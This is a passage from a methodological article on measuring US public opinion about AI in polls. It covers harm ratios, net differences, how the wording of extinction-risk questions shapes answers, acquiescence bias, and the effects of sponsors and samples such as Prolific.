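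With so few optimists, the interval becomes unreliable, because the delta method assumes that the errors are small compared with the shares. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) derives a rule of thumb for the minimum sample size and supports it with simulations. For a harm ratio, the count of optimists matters most. Annenberg's full sample had well over 200 optimists, which is plenty, but 16% of its 115 independents is only about 18 people. For a group that small, it is better to report the shares and leave out the ratio.

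### Ratio or net difference

Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the variance of the net difference in a simple random sample as [*h* + *g* − (*h* − *g*)²]/*n*. With this variance multiplied by *D*, Annenberg's net difference of 25 points has a margin of error of 5.1 points either way. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* offers the shortcut of doubling the margin for a single share, which would give 7 points here. Doubling works well when nearly everyone takes a side, as in most election polls, but it makes the margin too wide when 41% of the sample are in the middle or undecided. A pollster with the raw data can score each respondent 1 for harm, −1 for good and 0 for anything else, and have software calculate the sampling error of the average.

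Both measures show the same side ahead, but they can differ on which of two results is worse. The table shows five of the 13 areas of life that Annenberg asked about in its two 2026 surveys.

| AI's impact over ten years on | Negative | Positive | Harm ratio (optimists) | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69.1% | 6.4% | 10.8 | 63 points |
| Children's safety online | 60.9% | 10.8% | 5.6 | 50 points |
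| Employment and jobs | 58.0% | 11.6% | 5.0 | 46 points |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51.4% | 12.4% | 4.1 | 39 points |
| US competition with China | 42.6% | 4.9% | 8.7 | 38 points |

Competition with China has the second-highest ratio of all 13 areas but only the fifth-highest net difference. Fewer than half of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on it, but the ratio is high because hardly anyone expects a positive one. The share expecting harm to jobs is 15 points larger, but the ratio is much smaller. The net difference, or simply the share expecting harm, is a better measure of where pessimism is most widespread. The ratio measures only how one-sided opinion is among people who expect either a positive or a negative effect.

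Undecided respondents also affect the ratio and the net difference differently. Dropping them, or dividing them in the same proportion as the decided respondents, doesn't change the ratio but raises Quinnipiac's net difference from 19 points to 22. Splitting them evenly keeps the net difference at 19 but lowers the ratio. Martin and colleagues prefer the ratio because they expect undecided people to divide roughly in proportion. They note that the ranking of the 1996 election polls by accuracy, which used differences in percentage points, depended on whether analysts had allocated the undecided.

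The argument is weaker for AI polls. In an election poll the two sides are usually of similar size, so the ratio is close to 1 and fairly stable. When one side is only 9% or 5%, the ratio's sensitivity to rounding and sampling is a bigger problem than the net difference's sensitivity to the undecided. Rounding can change Gallup's net difference of 30 points by at most one point.

A ratio can be rewritten as the share expecting harm among those who took a side, *h*/(*h* + *g*). Gallup's 4.3 becomes 81%, and the rounding range of 4.1 to 4.6 becomes 80% to 82%. This share carries the same information as the ratio, but it can't exceed 100%, however few optimists there are, and small errors no longer look large. But readers can easily mistake the 81% for the share of the whole public that expects harm, which is 39% in Gallup's data.

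### What to publish together

A report should always give the full distribution first, including the middle answer and the undecided, because a reader can calculate every other figure from it but can't recover it from a ratio. However, four or five percentages are hard to remember and hard to compare with another poll that offered different answers. A ratio is a useful one-line addition, as long as the writer states the comparison group and gives an interval. The writer should also give the net difference with the ratio when fewer than about 15% of respondents are optimists, or when ranking several topics.

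Pollsters should calculate the ratio from unrounded shares and print it with at most one decimal place. When fewer than 10% of respondents are optimists, even one decimal is too many, so "about four to one" is precise enough for Gallup's result. Pollsters should also publish the sample size and say whether the margin of error includes the design effect, so that others can check the interval. If *u* is larger than *h* − *g*, they should say that the undecided could reverse which group is larger.

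Two sentences can report all of this for Annenberg's spring survey: "Forty-two percent of US adults expect AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, 17% expect a positive one, 32% expect both equally and 9% are not sure. Pessimists outnumber optimists by about 2.5 to 1 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.0), a net difference of 25 points, give or take 5."

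## Asking about human extinction and catastrophe

Some pollsters ask about human extinction, the worst harm AI could do. The ratio in these polls depends heavily on whether they ask how concerned people are, how large the risk is, or whether extinction is likely.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. That same month, Public First asked 2,064 US adults, in a poll for Politico, how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% thought the risk was very small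 or nonexistent (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Subject of the question | First share | Second share | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
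| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | 25% not concerned | 2.9 |
| Politico, September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher | 22% very small or none | 2.9 |
| The Argument, May–June | Whether extinction is likely | 27% likely | 73% at most | 0.4 at least |

Jain's summary doesn't separate the 73% of voters who didn't call extinction likely into those who thought it unlikely and those who weren't sure. More voters could have answered "likely" than "unlikely" only if over 46% were unsure. Even on who should regulate AI, only 33% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure, so "unlikely" was almost certainly the more common answer in The Argument's poll, unlike in the other two polls. If 20% of its voters were unsure, the ratio of "likely" to "unlikely" was 27/53, or about 0.5.

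Differences in wording explain the gap more simply than a change in opinion does, since it is hard to believe that the share of Americans expecting extinction more than doubled over one summer. Part of the gap may still be a real change. Landymore notes that in the days before Politico's poll, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive called for AI companies to slow down.

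### Where to divide a scale of risk

Politico's answers form a scale, so anyone who wants a ratio has to decide where on it "expecting extinction" begins.

| Counted as expecting extinction | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk or higher (63%) | Very small or none (22%) | 2.9 |
| Significant risk or higher (37%) | Very small or none (22%) | 1.7 |
| Significant risk or higher (37%) | Moderate, very small or none (48%) | 0.8 |
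| Almost certain (17%) | Very small or none (22%) | 0.8 |

The result depends on how we count the 26% who chose "moderate". Most of them are probably not predicting extinction, just as a doctor who finds a moderate risk of a heart attack doesn't expect the patient to have one. Respondents may also use the word for very different probabilities. One may mean a 40% chance, and another a 2% chance that seems high because extinction would be so terrible. Only the 17% who said "almost certain" clearly predicted extinction, although many of the 20% who said "significant" may also think it more likely than not.

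Answers to another question in the same poll suggest that many people chose "moderate" without much alarm. The Express Tribune reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks. At least 15% of the sample therefore saw a moderate or higher risk of humanity's destruction but did not choose a pause.

Journalists reported these answers as feelings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses "fear" in its headline, and Landymore's uses "terrified". Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) reports the answers accurately but then treats them as evidence of how deeply people dislike AI. Public First had asked how large the risk was, and people can rate a risk as moderate without feeling much about it.

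Jain's headline errs in the other direction. The 27% of voters it describes as thinking AI "could" end humanity had said that extinction was likely. Presumably many more think it could happen.

### Concern without expectation

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% thinks it very unlikely but still has good reason to be very concerned, because a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Answers to a question about concern therefore reflect both how likely people think extinction is and how bad they think it would be.

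Quinnipiac's figures suggest that people can be concerned about extinction without predicting it. In the poll in which 73% were concerned about human survival, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. So at least 20% were concerned about survival but did not expect more harm than good in their own lives, and few of them can have been predicting that AI would kill everyone in their lifetimes.

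YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggested that respondents to this question might be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some combination. It therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately in a poll of 2,444 adults from Prolific, and adjusted the results to match the US population.

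Nine percent of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Worry was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. People who worry about AI may mostly be thinking of jobs or scams.

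Respondents may also have hidden their real views about extinction to avoid seeming unhinged or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who had said so themselves. Respondents may have attributed to others a belief they didn't want to admit, but they may also have guessed badly.

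The YouGov poll that prompted this work is some evidence against a large gap between concern and perceived likelihood. In it, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to do so. But the likelihood question gave no time span, so "likely" could mean likely eventually. In 2023, YouGov found that 51% of Americans thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within the next thousand years. Someone with that view might call extinction from AI likely without expecting it for centuries.

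"Not concerned" is an even poorer measure of scepticism than "concerned" is of belief. More than half of Quinnipiac's 25% chose "not so concerned", which people can choose even if they think extinction is possible or fairly likely. Someone who expects disaster may be unconcerned because they are 80 and expect it in 2090, or because they think nothing can prevent it. Nearly all of Jain's 27% left AI out of their two most important issues, so people evidently can think extinction likely and still consider other issues more important. The errors on the two sides need not cancel out, so no standard correction can turn a ratio of concern into a ratio of belief.

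### Could, will and if

Some questions about concern give ratios well below three to one. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults that November how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Eighteen percent were very concerned, 25% somewhat, 24% not very and 23% not at all, while 11% weren't sure. The ratio of concerned to unconcerned people was 0.9, less than a third of Quinnipiac's. In a survey of 1,110 adults a year later, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were concerned.

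Concern has risen since then, but not enough to explain the whole difference. YouGov reported a rise in 2025 in the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. Unless moderates were far more concerned than either group, the national share was well below Quinnipiac's 73%.

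The Quinnipiac and YouGov results probably differ mainly because Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival. "Could" and "potentially" both make it easier to agree, and humanity might survive such a threat. YouGov asked about the end of the human race as a definite event. YouGov also shows its online respondents a "not sure" option, while Quinnipiac interviews people by phone.

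A broader YouGov question in March 2026 also found low concern. Asked whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, 41% said they were and 45% said they were not. Logically, the share concerned should be at least as large as the share concerned about AI, because "a technology" covers both AI and other dangers such as nuclear weapons. Yet six months later Quinnipiac found 73% for AI alone. Perhaps people need to hear a specific danger named before it concerns them, or perhaps the words "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question explain most of the difference.

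The share of people worried about AI is easier to interpret alongside the share worried about another danger. In 2023, about 70% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, compared with the 46% concerned about AI. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. It has also found that the British public is much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. But people who rank AI below other dangers may still think the danger from AI is substantial, since someone could believe that AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war 30%.

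Concern about extinction also follows a different pattern across groups than concern about general harm. In YouGov's 2023 data, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. On Annenberg's general question in 2026, however, non-users were the most pessimistic. The surveys are years apart, but they are a reason not to treat concern about extinction as a stronger form of ordinary pessimism. Many non-users may dislike what AI is already doing and regard extinction as science fiction.

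Respondents may also imagine different causes of disaster. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Harm to people could mean a few deaths or billions, so the CBS finding does not belong in a ratio about extinction.

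"Catastrophe" is vaguer than extinction, and pollsters who ask about it often add examples. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The ratio of yes to no is 3.7, but someone thinking only of blackmail would have said yes.

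Other pollsters ask about harm under a stated condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone could answer "very likely" to this question and "unlikely" to one without the condition. Suppose they think that harm is 80% likely without safeguards and 5% likely with them, and that there is a one-in-four chance of having no safeguards. Their overall estimate is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 24%.

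A third common question is whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that a YouGov poll of voters the following month found 70% agreement. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can agree that governments should try to prevent it, so dividing 59 by 26 does not give the ratio of people who expect extinction to those who do not.

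### Asking for a percentage

Words such as "likely" and "moderate" mean different things to different people, so some pollsters ask for a number. Respondents may choose from a set of ranges (bands), move a slider, or type a number in a box.

GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* for Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey shows that 573 respondents used seven bands to rate the chance of AI causing widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment within ten years. The survey described this as a risk to at least a tenth of the world's population, a much lower threshold than extinction.

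| Chance within ten years | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 11% |
| 5–20% | 16% |
| 20–40% | 16% |
| 40–60% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 12% |
| 80–95% | 8% |
| More than 95% | 8% |
| Don't know | 9% |

Twenty-eight percent of respondents put the chance above 60% and 44% put it below 40%, a ratio of 0.6. Counting the 40–60% band, which the questionnaire labelled "equally likely as unlikely", with those expecting harm would raise the ratio to 1.1, and counting it with the other group would lower it to 0.4. Which group is larger therefore depends on how that band is counted.

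That band was the most common answer for AI and for seven of the other 14 risks in the survey, including food crises, synthetic biology and weapons of mass destruction. So many people probably did not judge such different dangers to have about an even chance of happening. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" often means "who knows?", and some respondents probably used the band that way even though they could choose "I don't know". A pollster can find out how many by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they mean an even chance or have no idea. Without that follow-up, it is best to leave the group out of the ratio and report its size.

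Asking people to type in a number shows more precisely where their answers cluster. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. A minority with very high answers pulls the mean up, so "the average American sees a 26% chance of extinction" describes very few people. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution.

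Two months earlier, its poll with verbal answers had found that 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". When the June poll asked for a number, only 13% gave zero. The June question covered a longer period, which accounts for some of the difference. But some people who answer "not at all likely" would probably put the chance at 1% or 5%, and being asked for a percentage may prompt people to give a number above zero.

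AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal comparison of answer formats. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, using a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges. The mean was 24% and the median 11%, but people who saw buttons gave substantially lower answers. One organiser suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A list with many small options and few large ones can lower estimates this way, and a list with few small options and many large ones may raise them.

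The respondents then read an argument about AI risk and answered again. People using the slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people using the other formats. AI Impacts thinks this is because it is hard to return a slider to the same point without remembering the number. Some apparent changes of opinion on a slider are therefore noise.

Bands have the opposite drawback, because they hide small changes and can make estimates look more exact than they are. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The study reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but those figures are only the midpoints of the bands. A move of one band could mean a change of a few points or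 of 20.

The Harvard figures are much higher than the 5% median among 1,321 AI researchers who typed their own numbers in 2023. Little of that gap can be attributed to the answer format, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

### Percentages or odds

The most dramatic evidence on formats comes from research that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

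In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It first gave them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

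The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the odds and how much from the examples. Asking for a percentage encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 in 100. The examples showed people that very rare events have odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. A split-sample experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group percentages with the same examples, and another group odds with more familiar examples, such as rolling a six.

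The effect on a ratio would depend on the threshold. If an analyst counted everyone who saw at least a 1% chance of extinction from AI as taking the risk seriously, at least half of the graduates would count in the first survey, where the median was 2%, but at least half would not in the second. A 50% threshold would be much more reliable, since most people were below it in both surveys. The experiment therefore undermines claims about how small the public thinks the risk is, but not the finding that most people think extinction is unlikely.

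People can also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. It recommends frequencies mainly for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and suggests presenting a statistic in more than one format.

Pollsters who want numerical probabilities should explain the scale first, then offer a text box that accepts decimals and a separate "don't know" option. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 0% meant an event would certainly never happen, 50% that it was as likely as not, and 100% that it was certain. Instructions like these should reduce careless answers of 50%, but they won't help respondents who have no opinion. Pollsters should then publish the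 median and the shares answering 0%, exactly 50% and more than 50%.

### A recommended pair of questions

For a ratio of people who expect extinction to people who don't, two verbal questions about the same event work better than a number.

1. "How likely or unlikely is it that AI will cause human extinction, meaning that no people are left alive, within the next 50 years?" The answers are very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, very unlikely and not sure.

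2. "Whatever you think the chances are, how concerned are you, if at all, that AI will cause human extinction within the next 50 years?" The answers are very concerned, somewhat concerned, not very concerned, not at all concerned and not sure.

The harm ratio uses only the first question. It is the share answering "likely" divided by the share answering "unlikely". The question leaves out "could", "risk" and "if", so respondents have to make a forecast. It also sets a time span, which matters because Rethink Priorities found that more than twice as many people expected extinction within 50 years as within ten.

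The first question has no middle answer, unlike the general question about harm and good. "About as likely as not" would attract people who have no idea, as the 40–60% band seems to have done in 2018, and "not sure" describes them better. But the few people who do see an even chance have to choose one side or say they aren't sure.

"Very unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and no chance at all. If that difference matters, the pollster can ask everyone who gives this answer whether they think extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely, or impossible. This is a better way to identify sceptics than counting people who aren't concerned.

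The two questions describe the same event over the same period, so a difference between their results is much easier to attribute to the verb. Half of the sample should get the questions in reverse order, in case being asked about concern first makes extinction seem more likely. The pollster should also publish how the answers overlap, including the share who think extinction is unlikely but are concerned about it, and the share who think it is likely but are not concerned.

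## Checking the wording, the sponsor and the sample

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 American adults about the good and bad effects of AI in several ways. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers. Negative views either outnumber positive ones almost two to one or are less common than them, depending on which items we pick.

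| Pair of items | Negative | Positive | Negative ÷ positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make life worse / better for the average person | 34.9% agree | 45.4% agree | 0.8 |
| AI will have harmful / valuable unintended outcomes | 69.5% agree | 51.7% agree | 1.3 |
| AI will be mostly or very risky / beneficial for society | 48.6% | 25.5% | 1.9 |
| AI will be mostly or very risky / beneficial for you personally | 24.1% | 25.3% | 1.0 |

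Respondents rated each item separately and could be in both columns, so none of these is a harm ratio. But the same people answered every item in the same survey, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the differences.

### Agreeing with both sides

Some of the agreement in surveys like this is acquiescence. People may agree with a statement because they aren't paying attention, have no view, or feel that disagreeing is rude. Looking for acquiescence requires a pair of opposed statements. Someone who thinks AI will make life better should disagree that it will make life worse, so the share who agree with the first statement should be about the same as the share who disagree with the second. In the Wisconsin survey, the two shares are 11 points apart.

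| Statement about the average person | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Pessimists ÷ optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make life better | 45.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% | 25.9/45.4 = 0.6 |
| AI will make life worse | 34.9% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 34.9/34.6 = 1.0 |

The first statement alone would have shown a clear lead for the optimists, and the second alone would have shown a tie. If acquiescence is equally strong for both statements, averaging the two results cancels it out. That gives 40.0% optimists (the average of 45.4 and 34.6) and 30.4% pessimists, a ratio of 0.8.

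Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap. A person who thinks AI will make shopping easier and jobs harder to find could sincerely agree with both statements, and a person who expects no change could disagree with both.

Acquiescence also doesn't explain why more people expected harmful unintended outcomes than valuable ones, since it should raise agreement with both. The word "unintended" probably makes people think of accidents. The published table of answers also has "consequences" in the harmful item but "outcomes" in the valuable one, and "consequences" sounds worse.

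### Experiments with opposite wordings

The best measurements of acquiescence come from experiments on political rumours. In December 2020, Seth Hill and Molly Roberts randomly gave people one of two opposite versions of a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share who accept the first version should equal the share who reject the second. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed the data and found an average gap of 15 points between these shares. When they repeated the experiment in August 2025, the gap was 12 points on Lucid, the online platform used in the original, and 5 points on Bovitz–Forthright, a better panel.

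Suppose the public is evenly divided about AI, but more people agree than disagree with a statement whichever way it is worded. If that gap is 12 points, 56% would agree that AI does more harm than good and 44% would disagree, so the ratio of people who expect harm to those who do not would be 1.3. If the statement were that AI does more good than harm, the ratio would be 0.8. With a 5-point gap, the two ratios would be 1.1 and 0.9.

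The Wisconsin researchers also used the Bovitz panel, but the gap between their two statements is about 10 points when scored the same way. Sincere mixed feelings may account for the rest, or people may acquiesce more about opinions than about facts. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that the size of the bias varies across samples and subjects, so an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a standard number of points.

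Cruz and colleagues recommend showing respondents both sides and asking which they think is more likely to be true. A researcher who has to use agree-or-disagree items should give random halves of the sample opposite versions.

Snagovsky and Stockemer (2025), in *Does it matter how we measure conspiracy beliefs?*, compared three question formats in an experiment with 3,518 Canadians. One group rated how likely a conspiratorial claim was, from "very likely" to "not likely at all". Another chose between the claim and an alternative explanation, and a third could also answer that the two were equally likely. The rating scale produced the most believers and the three-way choice the fewest, with a ratio of about two to one for many claims and more than three to one for some. The effect on AI questions is probably smaller, because a few careless answers can double the measured share of people who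 hold a rare belief, but not a share that is already 40%. A poll that asks only how likely AI is to do harm may still record more pessimists than one that also offers the opposite view.

### Wordings that campaign groups use

In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes and 17% said no when asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous". "Could" sets a low bar, so even an AI enthusiast could easily say yes. The question also gives weapons and blackmail as examples but mentions no benefits, and "yes" is both the agreeable answer and the one the campaign group would prefer.

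The same questionnaire has two questions that state both sides. In one, 54% preferred more government oversight even if AI progress is slower, and 23% preferred faster progress even if there is less oversight, a ratio of 2.3. This is a fair choice because each option has a drawback.

The other question offers two positions, but hardly anyone who favours limited liability would describe their position the way the question does. Fifty-nine percent chose the option that people who suffer from faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold companies liable. Twenty percent chose the alternative, in which Congress protects AI companies even if their services help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

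The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports two surveys of likely voters from January and February 2026. The institute says its purpose is to educate policymakers and the public about the need for oversight of AI. In eight states with competitive Senate races, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. "Guardrails" is an attractive word, and no regulation is the most extreme alternative. If these were the only choices, people who wanted just a few light rules had to choose guardrails.

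However, the same survey produced a lower ratio than Pew, a nonpartisan pollster, found on a similar subject. In the institute's survey, 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential growth, a ratio of 2.9. Pew's ratio in June was 5.8. The two surveys asked different people and used different wording, and Pew offered a middle answer. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to check the wording, but we can't assume it makes the ratio too high.

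The Future of Life Institute's poll tested arguments on both sides. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a description of "Expert-level AI", which ended with a sentence about what its proponents and critics believe. They then rated seven benefits as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. Between 57% and 83% called each benefit a good reason, and between 59% and 64% said the same of each risk. The average was slightly higher for the benefits.

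The later description of "Superhuman AI" was less neutral. Respondents were told that many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. This may be true, but it makes the technology sound harder to control.

The ratio also depends on how the pollster grouped the answers. Bryson Gillette classed 56% of adults as "not bought in" to expert-level AI, including those who would develop it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Many of them may expect it to do a great deal of good. The size of the "bought in" group is also unclear, because the report gives it as just under one in ten in the summary and 17% on a later page. The ratio of "not bought in" to "bought in" is about 6 with the first figure and 3.3 with the second, so anyone quoting it should ask the pollster which figure is right.

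Polls that AI companies pay for need the same checks, but for bias in the opposite direction. In the same survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI and 8% said it was a bad one, a ratio of ten to one that such a company might like to quote. This ratio is no better a measure of opinion on AI than the 63% to 17% on dangerous uses, because each question is about an outcome on which almost everyone agrees, not about whether people expect more good or more harm overall.

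### A more neutral question about a pause

In spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov asked Americans whether they supported such a pause. It tried three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Across the three, support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%.

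*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes how Rethink Priorities checked this result with a more neutral text. It said only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and it added the view of others who disagreed. Support for a pause was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% answering "don't know". There were 2.0 supporters for every opponent, compared with 2.5 to 3.2 in YouGov's polls.

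Elsey and Moss suggest that the neutral text may explain the lower support. But one of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of opposition, and its result of 60% to 21% was no lower than the others. The sample may have mattered more, because Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from Prolific.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the same questions about AI from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 on commercial panels run by Ipsos and others. Both samples were surveyed in November and December 2024 and weighted to match the census. A ban on developing sentient AI had the support of 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the commercial panel sample. That nine-point gap is about as large as the drop in support for a pause from YouGov's poll to Rethink Priorities' poll.

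### Opposite results in the same year

The same Rethink Priorities poll produced a much larger discrepancy with the Monmouth University Poll. Rethink Priorities modelled its question about good and harm on Monmouth's but found far more optimists than pessimists.

| 2023 | Monmouth, January | Rethink Priorities, April |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 41% | 31% |
| More good than harm | 9% | 48% |
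| Equal | 46% | 19% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 3% | 2% |
| Harm ratio (optimists) | 4.6 | 0.6 |

Chance can't explain a 39-point difference in the share of optimists, since Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points. The sponsor's interest can't explain it either, because Rethink Priorities hoped to inform efforts to reduce the risks of AI and had no obvious reason to want the public to be optimistic.

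Rethink Priorities offered several degrees of good and harm, while Monmouth offered only three answers. Elsey and Moss thought the finer scale might have increased the share choosing the middle, but that share was 27 points lower than Monmouth's. The milder answers probably drew out people who leaned slightly one way. But the scale can't fully explain the difference between the polls, because there is no reason it would turn pessimists into optimists. Even if all 27 points had moved to "more good" in Monmouth's poll, optimists would have reached only 36%, still below the 41% who chose "more harm".

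**The wording.** Monmouth's interviewers first defined AI as computers that can "think for themselves", then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able" to develop them, as if AI didn't exist yet. Elsey and Moss suggest that this made people imagine hostile machines. Gallup's result from the same year is evidence against this. Gallup asked about what AI does, and 40% said more harm than good. Another 50% said equal amounts, according to Gallup's 2025 report, which leaves about 10% for more good. These figures are almost identical to Monmouth's. Gallup's survey was also online, so speaking to an interviewer probably isn't what made Monmouth's respondents gloomy.

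Monmouth asked about good and harm before it asked about jobs, cheating, military drones and the threat to human existence, so those subjects can't have affected the answers about good and harm. If Rethink Priorities asked its questions in the order in which it reports them, its respondents had just been thinking about human extinction, which should have made them more pessimistic. Ordinary harms may instead have seemed minor after questions about extinction, but no experiment has tested this on these questions.

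Rethink Priorities set no quotas for its Prolific sample. It used a statistical model to adjust the results for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, but not for how much people used AI. In Annenberg's 2026 surveys, heavy users of AI were more optimistic than non-users. Pauketat and colleagues compared a Prolific sample with another sample and found that 64% of the Prolific respondents had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the others. The Prolific respondents also saw less risk from AI.

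Weighting for AI use might not have solved the problem. Pauketat and colleagues found that demographics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the differences between their samples. People who join Prolific may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The comparison is also limited because the other sample came from online panels too, not from random selection.

Prolific respondents are not more favourable to AI on every question. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, compared with 55% on a very similar question in the earlier Monmouth University Poll.

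Together, the scale and the sample could explain most of the reversal. Suppose the Prolific sample shifted ten points from harm to good, and the finer scale moved 27 points from the middle to good. Monmouth's figures would become 31% for harm and 46% for good, close to what Rethink Priorities found. But this assumes that nobody who left the middle leaned towards harm, which is unlikely. When Monmouth asked about quality of life without offering a middle answer, more people chose each side than on its question about society.

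To settle the matter, a pollster would have to randomly split both a Prolific sample and a probability sample in half, and give each half a different set of answer options. Until someone does, Monmouth and Gallup are the better guides to opinion in 2023, because they recruited people at random and reached nearly the same result by different methods.

### Who fills in the questionnaire

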